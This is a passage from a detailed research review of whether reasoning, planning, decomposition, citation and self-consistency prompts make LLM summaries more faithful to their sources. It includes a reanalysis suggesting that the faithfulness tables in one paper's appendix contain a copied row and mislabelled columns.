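The paper's appendix contains two errors that affect how to read these averages. The first is that the chain-of-thought row has the same SummaC and AlignScore results, to two decimal places, in the zero-shot table and the two-shot table, where prompts include two worked examples. The ROUGE averages differ (17.47 zero-shot and 21.40 two-shot), so the model must have written different summaries, and one of the faithfulness rows is almost certainly a copying error. Six of the same numbers also appear in the two-shot row for o1, a different model. The 60.9 for chain of thought may therefore not be a zero-shot score.

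The second error seems to be in the column labels. Eight of the twelve rows in the zero-shot faithfulness table, including the one for the plain prompt, make sense only if their columns run in alphabetical order, from ArXiv to WikiHow, and not in the printed order, which starts with CNN/DM. Three checks support this reading:

- With the printed labels, adding two examples to self-consistency would raise its AlignScore on news articles from 6 to 41 and lower it on scientific papers from 53 to 8. The average change per dataset would be 29 points. With alphabetical labels it is 3.
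- Yuan and Zhang write that AlignScores on tables were 98% to 100% for all methods. That is nearly true with alphabetical labels, where the lowest score is 96%. With the printed ones, decomposition scores 76%.
- They also ran the plain prompt on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its thinking budget at zero. It scored 49 on news, 88 on scientific papers and 99 on tables. GPT-4.1's scores are 46, 83 and 98 with alphabetical labels, but 83, 56 and 94 with the printed ones.

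The mislabelling also affects the paper's results by document type. In the published grouping, chain of thought beats the plain prompt on short documents by 68.4 to 60.6. With the labels corrected, the plain prompt comes out ahead with 70.6. Yuan and Zhang also recommend the citation strategy as the most faithful zero-shot choice for scientific papers, although its corrected AlignScore there is only 11.9.

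The next table is a new calculation from the appendix, not a result Yuan and Zhang report. It gives zero-shot AlignScores, with alphabetical labels for the eight affected rows. The chain-of-thought row is unchanged from the published version because it already fits the printed labels, but it may contain two-shot scores.

| Documents | Plain | Chain of thought | Planning | Decomposition | Self-consistency |
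|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 83.5 | 7.5 | 10.9 | 66.1 | 6.4 |
| Novels | 72.4 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| News articles | 45.6 | 42.7 | 32.4 | 37.9 | 40.4 |
| Groups of news stories | 40.7 | 39.8 | 40.0 | 44.3 | 39.7 |
| Reddit posts | 56.3 | 49.9 | 56.6 | 55.4 | 53.1 |
| Chats | 86.8 | 86.6 | 87.7 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| Tables | 98.4 | 99.5 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 95.9 |
| How-to articles | 93.8 | 94.2 | 83.9 | 76.5 | 88.8 |
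| **Average of all eight** | 72.2 | 60.9 | 60.3 | 67.5 | 60.0 |
| **Average without scientific papers** | 70.6 | 68.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 | 67.7 |

(The average for decomposition comes out at 67.5, slightly above the published 67.3.)

Most of the plain prompt's lead over self-consistency comes from scientific papers. The lead is 12.2 points with them and 2.9 points without them. Even if the table's columns are mislabeled, a single column accounts for most of the difference.

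### Is the drop on scientific papers real?

An AlignScore of 6 would mean that the source supports almost nothing in a summary. That is hard to believe of GPT-4.1, and three other results are evidence against it.

SummaC shows no such collapse on scientific papers, where the plain prompt scores 45.5 and self-consistency 40.4. That gap is about the same size as the one on news articles. The two human raters saw almost no difference on the scientific papers, giving the plain prompt 4.15 out of 5 for faithfulness and self-consistency 4.20.

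The third reason for doubt is that self-consistency uses exactly the same instructions as the plain prompt to draft summaries. The model writes three drafts, then a judge picks one and returns its text unchanged. The chosen summaries of scientific papers were shorter than the plain ones, but picking one of three ordinary summaries shouldn't turn mostly supported text into mostly unsupported text.

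The length of the papers doesn't explain the drop by itself. AlignScore keeps only the best-matching chunk of the source for each summary sentence, so a longer paper offers more chunks that might support the sentence. However, Zhong and Litman tested a range of metrics on four long-document datasets in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* and found that scoring long documents remains difficult. A fault in how some of the runs were processed or scored seems more likely than a real loss of faithfulness, but only rerunning the experiment could confirm it. Other researchers could do so, since Yuan and Zhang have released their code.

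With the scientific papers excluded, the plain prompt still scores higher than all eight strategies on both metrics, by 1.1 to 3.9 points on AlignScore and 0.4 to 4.3 points on SummaC. But all eight comparisons use the same set of plain summaries, so if that set scored well by luck, the plain prompt would lead in every one. Yuan and Zhang ran each prompt once per document and give no margins of error. AlignScore also detects errors unreliably. The corrected numbers are compatible with a small loss of faithfulness or with no effect, and there is no sign in them that the strategies help on average.

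### The chain-of-thought prompt did not ask for written reasoning

A more basic problem is that the prompt may not have tested chain of thought. The news version instructs GPT-4.1 to identify the important entities, dates, events and outcomes "internally", and then to write only the final summary. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning-tuned model, so it has no separate reasoning trace for this step and begins the summary immediately.

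Wei and colleagues found that the benefit of chain of thought in mathematics seems to depend on writing out the steps. If the same is true of summaries, a prompt that forbids written steps is unlikely to help much. Testing such a prompt also can't show whether a mistake in an early step will end up in the summary, which is the main worry about reasoning. Yuan and Zhang tested something closer to a checklist of things to include.

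With the checklist, summaries averaged 38% of the length of the source, compared with 29% for the plain prompt, and their abstractiveness rose from 61% to 66%. Both changes complicate the comparison. Automatic metrics tend to give reworded text lower scores even when it is accurate, so some of the two-point gap may come from rewording. Longer summaries also have more room for errors that an average can hide. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of being supported, a summary with 10 claims would be entirely faithful about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and one with 20 claims about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A metric that averages over sentences would score the two about the same.

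The human raters did not assess any chain-of-thought summaries, so their ratings can't help answer this question. The LLM judge gave these summaries 4.98 out of 5 for faithfulness, but it scored nearly everything else about as high.

Each strategy also had essentially one wording, adjusted only for the type of document. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025) compares several zero-shot prompts on CNN/DM articles. Mistral-7B had its best ROUGE scores with the first prompt and Gemma-7B with the third. ROUGE doesn't measure faithfulness, but if the best instruction varies between models even when none asks for reasoning, a two-point difference between single prompts could come from wording alone.

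### Planning

In the planning strategy, GPT-4.1 writes a plan before it summarises, specifying the document type, the goal, the audience, a suitable style, a target length and three to five categories of information to cover. It then receives the document again, with the plan and an instruction to follow the plan strictly.

The plan contains decisions about the summary and few, if any, facts from the document. A plan for the Turku library notice might list "reason for closure" and "duration" without recording that the repairs take six weeks. It therefore gives the model little or nothing to check a draft against. It may also lead the model to add unsupported details, because a model that must cover a category will try to fill it even when the document contains little on it. Yuan and Zhang don't test that explanation.

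The planning prompt had the lowest average SummaC and ROUGE scores of the nine prompts. On the corrected labels, its AlignScores were within a point of the plain prompt's for five types of document. Apart from scientific papers, its scores were well below the plain prompt's on news articles (32.4 against 45.6) and how-to articles (83.9 against 93.8). Like the chain-of-thought summaries, its summaries were longer and more reworded, so the same caution applies.

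### Decomposition

The idea behind decomposition is that a model is less likely to overlook or confuse details in a short passage than in a long document. This is risky when a detail in one passage depends on another passage.

This went wrong with an article on cutting vegetables into thin sticks, which recommends a length of 2 to 3 inches for cooking and allows slightly longer pieces for eating raw. The plain summary kept that distinction, but the decomposition summary gave 2 to 3 inches as the length for all the sticks. It also added that a consistent size helps with "even cooking and presentation", which is sensible but isn't in the article.

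Yuan and Zhang blame the first error on the loss of context between chunks, and their prompts could explain this loss. In their paper's formula, the model writes the final summary from both the document and the partial summaries, but the merging prompt contains only the partial summaries and some short supporting notes. If the first step drops a condition from the summaries and the notes, the second step can't recover it. The merging prompt also omits the plain prompt's instruction not to add information.

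A reference-based score would not penalize the error with the lengths, or would even reward it, because the human-written reference contains the same error. Its instruction is to chop the vegetables into 2- to 3-inch chunks, with no mention of cooking.

The pattern holds across how-to articles, where the human raters scored decomposition at 4.15 for faithfulness, against 4.60 for the plain prompt. The corrected AlignScores also fall, from 93.8 with the plain prompt to 76.5 with decomposition. With the printed labels, AlignScore would slightly favour decomposition here, which is another reason to distrust those labels. Instructions often contain many conditions, so it makes sense that splitting them up would make the summaries less faithful. On tables, though, the raters preferred decomposition, by 4.30 to 3.90, and on scientific papers they saw little difference, at 4.20 to 4.15. The two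 methods' identical overall averages therefore hide sizeable differences in opposite directions on how-to articles and tables, though the exact size of these differences is uncertain with only two raters.

Other ways of dividing the work might avoid the problem. *Improving Faithfulness of Large Language Models in Summarization* (2024) proposes SliSum, which summarizes overlapping windows of text, so a condition cut off at the edge of one window can appear whole in the next. The method is meant to correct models' known tendency to draw on the beginning and end of long documents and neglect the middle. SliSum also compares the overlapping summaries, so any benefit may not come from the splitting alone.

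Splitting up a question carries similar risks. *FaVe* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that answer a complex question through a chain of simpler ones, looking up information for each. The chain is meant to make long answers more complete and easier to verify, but the study found that it often made them less complete and harder to verify. The simpler questions also often failed to address the original one unless they were checked first.

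### Other direct tests

In *LMU at PerAnsSumm 2025*, Ağustoslu (2025) reports the reverse of the trade-off that Yuan and Zhang describe. Ağustoslu's competition entry used two compressed models from Meta's Llama family to summarise answers to health questions. SumCoT prompting made the summaries more factually accurate but lowered their ROUGE and BERTScore results.

Both prompts have the model look for much the same things in a document, but SumCoT, in its original form, also has it write down notes before summarising. That could explain the opposite results, and it would fit what Wei and colleagues found in mathematics. But the models, documents and measures also differ, and a single competition entry is too little evidence to settle the matter. A much better test would be to give one model the same checklist with and without written notes.

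In *A framework for evaluating factual consistency in automated text summarization*, Islam and Oussalah (2026) tested eight language models on five datasets of news, scientific literature and conversations. They used five prompts: zero-shot, few-shot, chain-of-thought, a structured form of chain-of-thought, and chain-of-verification. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues introduced chain-of-verification in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. In this method, the model drafts a response, plans questions to check it, answers them independently so that the draft doesn't bias the answers, and then writes a final version.

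Few-shot prompting, which shows the model examples, did best in most domains, ahead of all three reasoning prompts. The exception was scientific literature. This doesn't show whether the reasoning prompts did better than a plain zero-shot prompt. Islam and Oussalah also found that the models' summaries contained 2 to 10 times as many separate facts as the human-written ones, with similar or better accuracy. A summary with ten times as many facts and the same accuracy per fact will contain about ten times as many errors.

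Chain of thought might also make errors harder to find. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) examines detectors that rely on signals such as the probability a model assigned to its words, its stated confidence, or the agreement between its repeated answers. As the title indicates, chain-of-thought prompting weakens these signals. The detectors don't compare an output with a source document, so the finding doesn't apply directly to metrics such as SummaC. It matters more to anyone who uses a model's apparent confidence to decide which summaries to check.

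### Biomedical and clinical prompts

Many medical studies test prompts on real documents, but few isolate the effect of reasoning. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (Jaaouine and King, 2025) tested six models with seven prompts on eight abstracts from yeast biotechnology papers, producing 336 summaries. The prompts included a baseline, two sets of more complex instructions, and versions that repeated parts of the source. The repetition significantly increased the overlap in wording between the summaries and the abstracts.

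Jaaouine and King present this as a sign that prompts could reduce hallucinations. But they compared each summary with its source, so the overlap scores mainly measure copying. A model given the same sentence several times will probably reuse more of its wording.

A clinical summary can use only words from the patient's record and still mislead a doctor about why the patient has come in. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* describes how GPT-4o, given a zero-shot prompt, wrote one-line summaries for emergency patients from their earlier notes and often presented past events as part of the current visit. The researchers responded by adding worked examples to the prompt rather than asking for reasoning. A written timeline might also have helped.

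In other clinical work, plain instructions were enough. *Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline*, a study of lymphedema (swelling caused by a build-up of lymph fluid), found that open-ended zero-shot prompts worked well for summarising notes. Extracting specific facts was harder because the model misinterpreted what counted as surgery or as a compressive wrap, so the prompts had to be reworded or given examples. The study also considers whether extracting facts from a summary instead of the original notes might gradually introduce distortions, a risk that decomposition shares. The reassurance it offers rests partly on findings outside medicine that models often do better when they use more tokens to reason. Given the results on summaries, those findings may not apply here.

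*Automated generation of discharge summaries* lists which changes to a prompt improved hospital discharge summaries in German. Describing the goal in detail and explaining what each section should contain helped, but setting a length or asking for correct grammar did not. The researchers judged whether they could see any improvement, so the results are weak evidence about faithfulness in particular. Still, the useful instructions came from people who knew what a discharge summary needs, whereas Yuan and Zhang's planning strategy left the model to work that out.

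*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a system for summarizing heart failure records that also relies on human planning. The system breaks the task into questions fixed in advance for the disease, extracts the relevant details and writes a summary with links to the original notes. Dividing the work by topic instead of by position in the text can keep facts about one problem together even when they come from different notes. In a pilot study, doctors who relied on the summaries often reviewed patients' charts faster without becoming less accurate. The pilot measured the doctors' work, not the faithfulness of each summary. The doctors could also check details through the links, so the benefit may have come as much from the links as from the questions.

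## Does it help if the reasoning must quote or cite the source?

Several other methods use intermediate text that quotes the document, answers questions from it or points to it, rather than a plan that only lists topics to cover.

| Method | What the model writes | An error it can prevent | An error it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract, then write | Sentences copied from the document, then a summary | A claim with no basis in the document | Loss of a fact or condition in a sentence the model didn't copy |
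| Answer questions, then write | Questions and short answers, then a summary | A wrong or missing date, name or number | A summary that repeats a wrong answer |
| Cite each sentence | A summary with pointers to source sentences | A claim with no source sentence behind it | False confidence in a claim that has a poor citation |
| List claims with evidence | The main claims and the support for each, then a summary | A central claim that lacks support | An overstated claim with evidence that only seems to fit |
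| Quote, then answer | Exact passages, then an answer | A changed figure or name | An answer that ignores a condition just outside the quotation |

None of these steps guarantees a faithful result. A model can copy "six weeks" correctly from the Turku library notice and still write "six months" in the summary.

### Extracting sentences

If the model writes its summary from the extract alone, it can't recover a sentence missing from the extract. Most of the evidence concerns a milder version, in which the model also receives the full document, but omissions still happen. In the article on cutting vegetables, Yuan and Zhang found that the extract-to-abstract summary left out the recommended length for cooking and the final step, which gives the thickness of the sticks. The summary was faithful to the article but too incomplete for a cook to follow.

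Exact copying can also mislead. Suppose a report reads, "The mayor praised the bridge. The chief engineer had warned about its cables. She resigned on Tuesday." A summary that copies only the first and last sentences suggests that the mayor resigned. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) is about faithfulness problems in summaries made entirely of copied sentences.

The strongest results in favour of extraction come from Zhang, Liu and Zhang's *Extractive Summarization via ChatGPT for Faithful Summary Generation* (2023). They had GPT-3.5 Turbo summarise documents either directly or after extracting two to six sentences as a guide. They scored faithfulness with the automatic metrics QuestEval and FactCC.

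| Documents | FactCC, direct | FactCC, extract first | QuestEval, direct | QuestEval, extract first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 9.5 | 60.4 | 40.8 | 49.5 |
| XSum news | 5.4 | 55.7 | 46.1 | 53.3 |
| CNN/DM news | 6.4 | 51.7 | 45.3 | 51.7 |
| PubMed papers | 8.4 | 26.4 | 42.8 | 44.3 |

The gains were much larger on FactCC than on QuestEval. On PubMed papers, the FactCC score tripled, while the QuestEval score rose by 1.5 points. Copying could explain part of the gains, since a model given extracted sentences may reuse their wording, and Ladhak and colleagues found that automatic faithfulness scores rise with copying. The comparison included no measure of copying and no human ratings.

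The choice of extracted sentences hardly affected the faithfulness scores. When Zhang and colleagues used extracts chosen to match the human reference summary as closely as possible, the FactCC score on CNN/DM was 53.7, only two points higher than with the model's own extracts. The model's extracts drew more heavily on the start of the article, so a summary based on them could score well and still miss a correction or qualification near the end.

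The human raters in Yuan and Zhang's study were less favourable to the method, ranking it last for faithfulness.

### Answering questions

Yuan and Zhang split question-guided summarising into three steps. First, the model writes four to eight questions about details such as people, dates, numbers and outcomes. It then answers them from the document alone and gives each answer a confidence score from 1 to 5. Finally, it writes the summary from the answers and the document, with an instruction to trust the document if the two conflict.

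That last instruction gives the model a chance to correct a wrong answer, but it helps less when the question contains a false assumption. A model asked "Why did the council reject the bridge?" may supply a reason even if the council approved the bridge.

A handful of questions may also be too few for a long document. The LLM judge gave question-guided summaries only 1.93 out of 5 for completeness on groups of news stories and 2.03 on novels, while plain summaries scored above 4.9 on both. But the question-guided summaries were longer than the plain ones, and their ROUGE scores were equal or slightly higher. Those results are hard to reconcile with such poor coverage, so there may have been a fault in the run or the scoring.

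### Citing each sentence

A model can choose its evidence before it writes, cite as it writes, or look for citations afterwards. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes citing during writing as better for factual grounding and citing afterwards as more flexible. The order matters because a citation can influence only the text written after it.

Yuan and Zhang number the document's sentences and ask GPT-4.1 to cite one to three of them in support of each summary sentence. The model must also explain why each point is important and rate the strength of the support. But their output template puts the complete summary before the citations, so if GPT-4.1 followed that order, it finished the summary before naming any evidence. Wei and colleagues found that, in mathematics, reasoning placed after the answer did about as well as no reasoning, so this template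 may lose much of the possible benefit.

The prompt also forbids copying the supporting sentences word for word, apart from short quotations. That could lower automatic scores even if the summaries are accurate. Without the suspect results for scientific papers, the citation prompt's average AlignScore was 1.1 points below the plain prompt's. The extraction prompt was 1.6 points below and the question prompt 3.9. These are small differences for such an unreliable metric. Yuan and Zhang scored the summaries but not the citations, so their results can't show whether the cited sentences supported the text.

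### Listing claims with their evidence

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct human test of evidence-based reasoning. It compared human-written summaries with those of five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The five datasets covered Chinese web novels, research papers explained for the public, groups of news articles, recorded scientific talks, and EU laws in 24 languages.

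In the main comparison, three raters judged the summaries of each of 1,820 documents. They saw the source and six summaries in random order, without being told who or what wrote them. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six. The human summaries ranked above a model's summaries 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. They scored higher than every model's summaries on informativeness and faithfulness, but those by GPT and Claude scored higher on coherence.

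Liu and colleagues then tested a different prompt on 120 other documents, 24 from each dataset. Each model had to list the three to five most important claims in the source, identify the evidence for each, and write the summary from that list. Raters saw only the summary. The table gives the average win rate of the human summaries, so a lower number is better for the models.

| Prompt | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
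|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default instructions | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Claims and evidence first | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

On faithfulness, the human win rate fell by three percentage points, or fewer than four documents in 120. Liu and colleagues think that listing claims may have led the models to ground their summaries more explicitly. The drop fits that explanation but could easily be due to chance. For a win rate of 0.68 in 120 independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about eight points either way. Several ratings per document should narrow that margin, though ratings of the same document aren't independent. The paper reports significance tests for the gaps between human and model summaries, but not for the difference between the two prompts.

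When a one-sentence request to summarise replaced the detailed default prompt, the human win rate on faithfulness rose from 0.68 to 0.74. That is twice the change from listing claims, although the sample was equally small.

The ratings may not measure strict faithfulness either. On the research papers, an automatic check against the source alone scored the human summaries lower (0.69) than the models' summaries (0.74 on average), because people had added background from outside the paper. But raters scored the human summaries higher for faithfulness on a sample of the same dataset. They seem to have either tolerated true additions or missed them. Raters would also have had difficulty checking summaries of the web novels, which can exceed 100,000 Chinese characters.

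This experiment has an advantage over Yuan and Zhang's chain-of-thought test because the models had to write down their claims and evidence. But some models of this generation reason without being prompted to, so the default condition may already have included reasoning. The results are averages over all five models and datasets, which could hide a benefit on laws and a loss on novels.

### Quoting before answering

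Quote-first prompting asks the model to copy the relevant passages exactly and then answer from them. A simple text search can confirm that a quotation, unlike a paraphrase, appears in the document, but not that the answer follows from it. If a contract allows cancellation "within 30 days" and the next sentence excludes sale items, a model that accurately quotes only the first sentence can still give a wrong answer about a sale item.

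Quoting the source looks best suited to preventing errors in single details. Liu and colleagues had the five models write abstracts of their own paper and found eight errors. Claude's abstract gave the number of linguistic metrics as eight instead of seven and named the wrong statistic for agreement between raters. A quotation would have put the correct number or name just above the summary. GPT's abstract named the wrong model as closest to the human summaries, and a model might need to compare several results to avoid that error.

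Direct evidence is missing, however. Neither Yuan and Zhang nor Liu and colleagues tested quote-first prompting. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) describes a closely related family of "attribution-first" methods, which select evidence before generating a response. The paper's experiments exclude these methods because they need several model calls and take longer to run.

### Real citations that don't support the sentence

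When a model answers from retrieved documents, it may cite a page that doesn't exist, or a real page that doesn't support the sentence it's cited for. A reader can catch the first error by clicking the link, but has to read the page to catch the second.

*MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark for answers about images and documents, measures support with two scores. A judge gives each answer sentence 1 if its citations fully support it, 0.5 if they partly do and 0 if they don't. For an answer with n sentences, where sentence aᵢ has the set of citations Cᵢ:

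recall = (1/n) Σᵢ s(aᵢ, Cᵢ)

precision = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/|Cᵢ|) Σⱼ s(aᵢ, cᵢⱼ)

Citation precision can be low even when an answer needs every source it cites, because precision tests a sentence's citations one at a time and averages the results, while recall tests them all together. In an example from Buchmann and Gurevych, a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. If the answer cites only the second, a judge might score both recall and precision at 0.5. Adding the first raises recall to 1, but precision stays at 0.5 if each document alone gives only partial support.

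Buchmann and Gurevych distinguish wrong answers from correct answers that have incomplete citations. They gave 18 models questions, each with about 20 documents, and measured how much of the necessary evidence the models cited when they answered correctly. GPT-5.2 cited all of it on one set of questions that needed a single document, but 87.0% on questions that needed two to four. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 99.8% and 76.1%. Even when an answer is correct, its citations may not let the reader verify every step behind it.

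### Does reasoning make citations more accurate?

Buchmann and Gurevych list reasoning and non-reasoning models separately. On questions that needed several documents, Phi-4 without reasoning cited 75.4% of the evidence behind its correct answers, and Qwen3-14B with reasoning cited 69.7%. On questions about invented news, Qwen3-14B cited 79.7% and Phi-4 cited 72.2%. Neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning, because the two models are different and answered different questions correctly.

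Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, come closer with two pairs of search-based models. They asked ten models 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange forums. Where they could retrieve a cited page, they used GPT-4o-mini to rate how well its text supported the citing sentence, on a five-level scale. These ratings agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample. Of the 761,495 citations checked, 30.6% failed.

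The failure rate counts only the two lowest levels, "fabricated" and "misattributed". "Contradicted" is apparently the next level up, so it isn't counted, and the true share of unfaithful citations could be higher.

| Model | Links that never worked | Unsupported citations | Responses with at least one unsupported citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 4.2% | 40.5% | 90.1% |
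| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 2.4% | 42.6% | 91.8% |
| Sonar | 2.3% | 34.1% | 87.1% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 2.1% | 18.0% | 56.4% |

With reasoning, Grok produced fewer dead links but slightly more citations that did not support its claims. Reasoning would have looked helpful if only working links had been counted, but reading the cited pages showed no improvement.

The difference is much larger for Perplexity's Sonar models, where the rate of unsupported citations is 16 points lower with the reasoning model. But Seo and colleagues compare Sonar Reasoning Pro with plain Sonar, so some of the gain could come from a stronger underlying model. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of search-based models, instead pairs Sonar Reasoning Pro with Sonar Pro, and Sonar Reasoning with plain Sonar. The Grok pair looks like the cleaner comparison, and its difference is close to zero.

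Sonar Reasoning Pro also cited less. Seo and colleagues could check an average of 6.8 citations per response, compared with 11.4 for Sonar. Based on the failure rates, about 5.6 of Sonar Reasoning Pro's citations were acceptable and 1.2 were unsupported, compared with 7.5 and 3.9 for Sonar. *Search Arena* also found that reasoning models cite fewer sources than their non-reasoning versions, and suggests that the reasoning models filter out irrelevant sources before they answer.

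Filtering could make citations more accurate, but a model can also lower its failure rate by leaving citations off doubtful sentences. Seo and colleagues' measure checks only sentences with citations, so an unsupported claim without a citation doesn't count as a failure.

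## Do sampling several drafts or revising a draft keep text closer to the source?

A model can also write several drafts and compare them, or write one draft and then correct it. Comparing drafts can remove an error only if the error varies from draft to draft, while revision can remove it only if the model detects something it missed the first time.

### What replaces the majority vote

A majority vote needs identical answers, which separately written summaries almost never are, so researchers have replaced the count in several ways.

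| Method | Procedure | What the model checks drafts against |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Pick the draft that shares the most words with the others | The other drafts |
| Universal self-consistency | Show a model all the drafts and ask which is the most consistent | The other drafts |
| Fine-grained self-consistency | Ask a model to extract what the drafts share and write a new version | The other drafts |
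| Atomic self-consistency | Split the drafts into claims, drop the rare ones and merge the rest | The other drafts |
| Rubric selection | Have a judge score each draft and pick the winner | The source document |

In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) sampled eight responses, put them all in one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% with this method and 90.4% when the most common answer was chosen by counting, so a model can judge agreement fairly well without an explicit count. On summaries of government reports, ROUGE-1 rose from 38.8 for a single draft to 40.2. On summaries of TV episode transcripts, it rose from 30.6 to 31.7, but BERTScore fell slightly.

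These scores measure overlap with a reference summary, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the summaries were faithful. They got higher ROUGE-1 scores, 42.4 and 33.0, by asking for the most detailed draft instead of the most consistent one. Much of the possible gain in ROUGE-1 therefore seems to come from including more detail, which also gives a summary more chances to be wrong.

Selecting a draft by word overlap did worse than picking one at random in *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). With GPT-3.5 on Daily Mail articles, it scored 36.9 on ROUGE-1, compared with 37.3 for a random draft. The paper's own method, fine-grained self-consistency, merges drafts and scored 38.6. GPT-4, judging overall quality, gave this method the top score on 54.0% of the articles, compared with 26.5% for universal self-consistency. This study also has no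 separate measure of faithfulness.

A merge of this kind also doesn't require the model to count how many drafts include each detail, even though the model is prompted for the consensus. In one example, five drafts describe the tennis player Andy Murray's upcoming wedding. The merged summary calls him a two-time Grand Slam champion, a detail from only one draft, but omits that the wedding is on Saturday, which three drafts mention.

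### Voting on claims

Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, do count. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Sample 50 answers to the same question.
2. Split each answer into sentences and treat each sentence as a claim.
3. Group sentences with similar meanings.
4. Discard any group with fewer members than a set threshold.
5. Take the longest sentence from each remaining group and have the model combine them into one answer.

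For questions whose answer is a list, each item counts as a claim. On one set of these questions, ChatGPT's precision (the share of its items that were correct) rose from 21.4% to 23.0%, and its recall (the share of the correct items it found) rose from 13.8% to 20.5%. Using the same votes only to remove items from a single answer raised precision more, to 24.2%, but lowered recall to 12.5%.

The vote explains only part of the gains. On a set of ambiguous questions that need longer answers, the share of expected short answers that appeared in the text rose from 37.1% to 44.1%, while the average length nearly doubled. When Thirukovalluru and colleagues merged randomly chosen groups instead of the largest ones, the share was 42.6%, so most of the improvement came from combining material. The vote mattered much more for the lists, where choosing groups at random cut precision to 11.9%.

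The models answered these questions from memory, so the results concern factuality rather than faithfulness to a source. Using the method for summaries would also require a stricter final step. The prompt for combining sentences includes the instruction to "add any missing details", and one of its worked examples names a character's father and mentions the Second World War, details found in none of the sentences being combined. In a summary, that instruction would allow unsupported material to be added after the vote.

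SliSum, a sliding-window method by Li, Li and Zhang, applies voting directly to summaries. The model summarises overlapping windows of the source, then the system groups statements about the same event and settles conflicts between them by majority vote. If each window is five times as long as the step from one window to the next, five windows cover most passages. Each window places the passage in a different context, so an error that depends on where the passage falls in the prompt may not recur in all five summaries. Li and colleagues report that the method produces more faithful summaries.

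### Why a vote can make an error more likely

Suppose a system writes five drafts and keeps a claim if at least three contain it. If the model includes the claim in a share p of its drafts of this document, and the drafts are independent, the probability that the claim survives is

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five drafts contain the claim. For p = 0.2 they are about 0.051, 0.006 and 0.0003, which add up to 0.058, or about 6%. For p = 0.7 they are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to 0.837, or about 84%.

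| Share of drafts with the claim | Survives if 3 of 5 drafts must agree | Survives if 8 of 15 must agree | Survives if 2 of 5 must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.4% | 26% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% | 66% |
| 70% | 84% | 95% | 97% |

Taking a majority vote across several drafts removes random errors but makes systematic ones more likely to appear. If a model summarising the library notice writes "six months" instead of "six weeks" in 20% of its drafts, the vote nearly always removes the mistake. But if the model strongly associates Turku with Finland and adds the country in 70% of its drafts, the addition is more likely to appear after the vote than in a single draft. Writing more drafts strengthens both effects.

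Voting can't distinguish an unsupported claim from an accurate one that the model often leaves out. If 40% of the drafts mention that the leak was above the reading room, the vote keeps that detail only 32% of the time. Lowering the threshold to two drafts raises this to 66%, but an error that appears in 20% of drafts then ends up in the summary 26% of the time, more often than in a single draft.

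The arithmetic also depends on correctly identifying when two sentences make the same claim. A tool that groups sentences by similarity might put "Repairs should take six weeks" together with "Repairs to the library should take six months". If the longest sentence represents the group, as in atomic self-consistency, the wrong duration could be selected even if most drafts had it right.

Selecting a whole draft has a similar weakness, and any errors in the chosen draft remain. Wang and colleagues tested programming problems for which GPT-3.5 had written one correct solution and four wrong ones. Universal self-consistency and word overlap each selected the correct solution 13.9% of the time, below the 20% expected from random choice. Programs differ from summaries, but choosing either by agreement can favour a shared mistake over a lone correct draft.

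*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) scores each response by its claims, raising the score for each claim that many other responses share and lowering it for each claim that few share. It then trains the model to prefer the high-scoring responses. This could make the model's occasional errors rarer, but it could also make its most common errors more frequent, because many responses would share them.

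### Rubric selection and the conflicting scores

A judge that reads the document can, in principle, reject an error that appears in all but one of the drafts. Yuan and Zhang tested a version in which the judge scores three drafts. Faithfulness and coverage each count for 35% of the score, and coherence and concision each count for 15%.

With these weights, the most faithful draft can lose. Suppose the judge scores each quality out of 5, and two drafts get the same marks for coherence and concision. If one gets 5 for faithfulness and 3 for coverage, and the other gets 4 for faithfulness and 5 for coverage, the less faithful draft wins by 0.35 points. If the judge is as lenient as G-Eval, which gave nearly every summary almost full marks for faithfulness, the winner will usually depend on the other three qualities.

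The selected drafts score far below the plain prompt's summaries on AlignScore, but human raters rated the two about equally faithful. The AlignScore averages cover eight types of document, while the human averages cover only three. The table below compares the scores on those three and corrects the mislabelled columns in the published AlignScore and SummaC results.

| Documents | AlignScore, plain | AlignScore, selected | SummaC, plain | SummaC, selected | Raters, plain | Raters, selected |
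|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 83.5 | 6.4 | 45.5 | 40.4 | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Tables | 98.4 | 95.9 | 27.4 | 23.3 | 3.90 | 4.10 |
| How-to articles | 93.8 | 88.8 | 34.8 | 33.2 | 4.60 | 4.50 |

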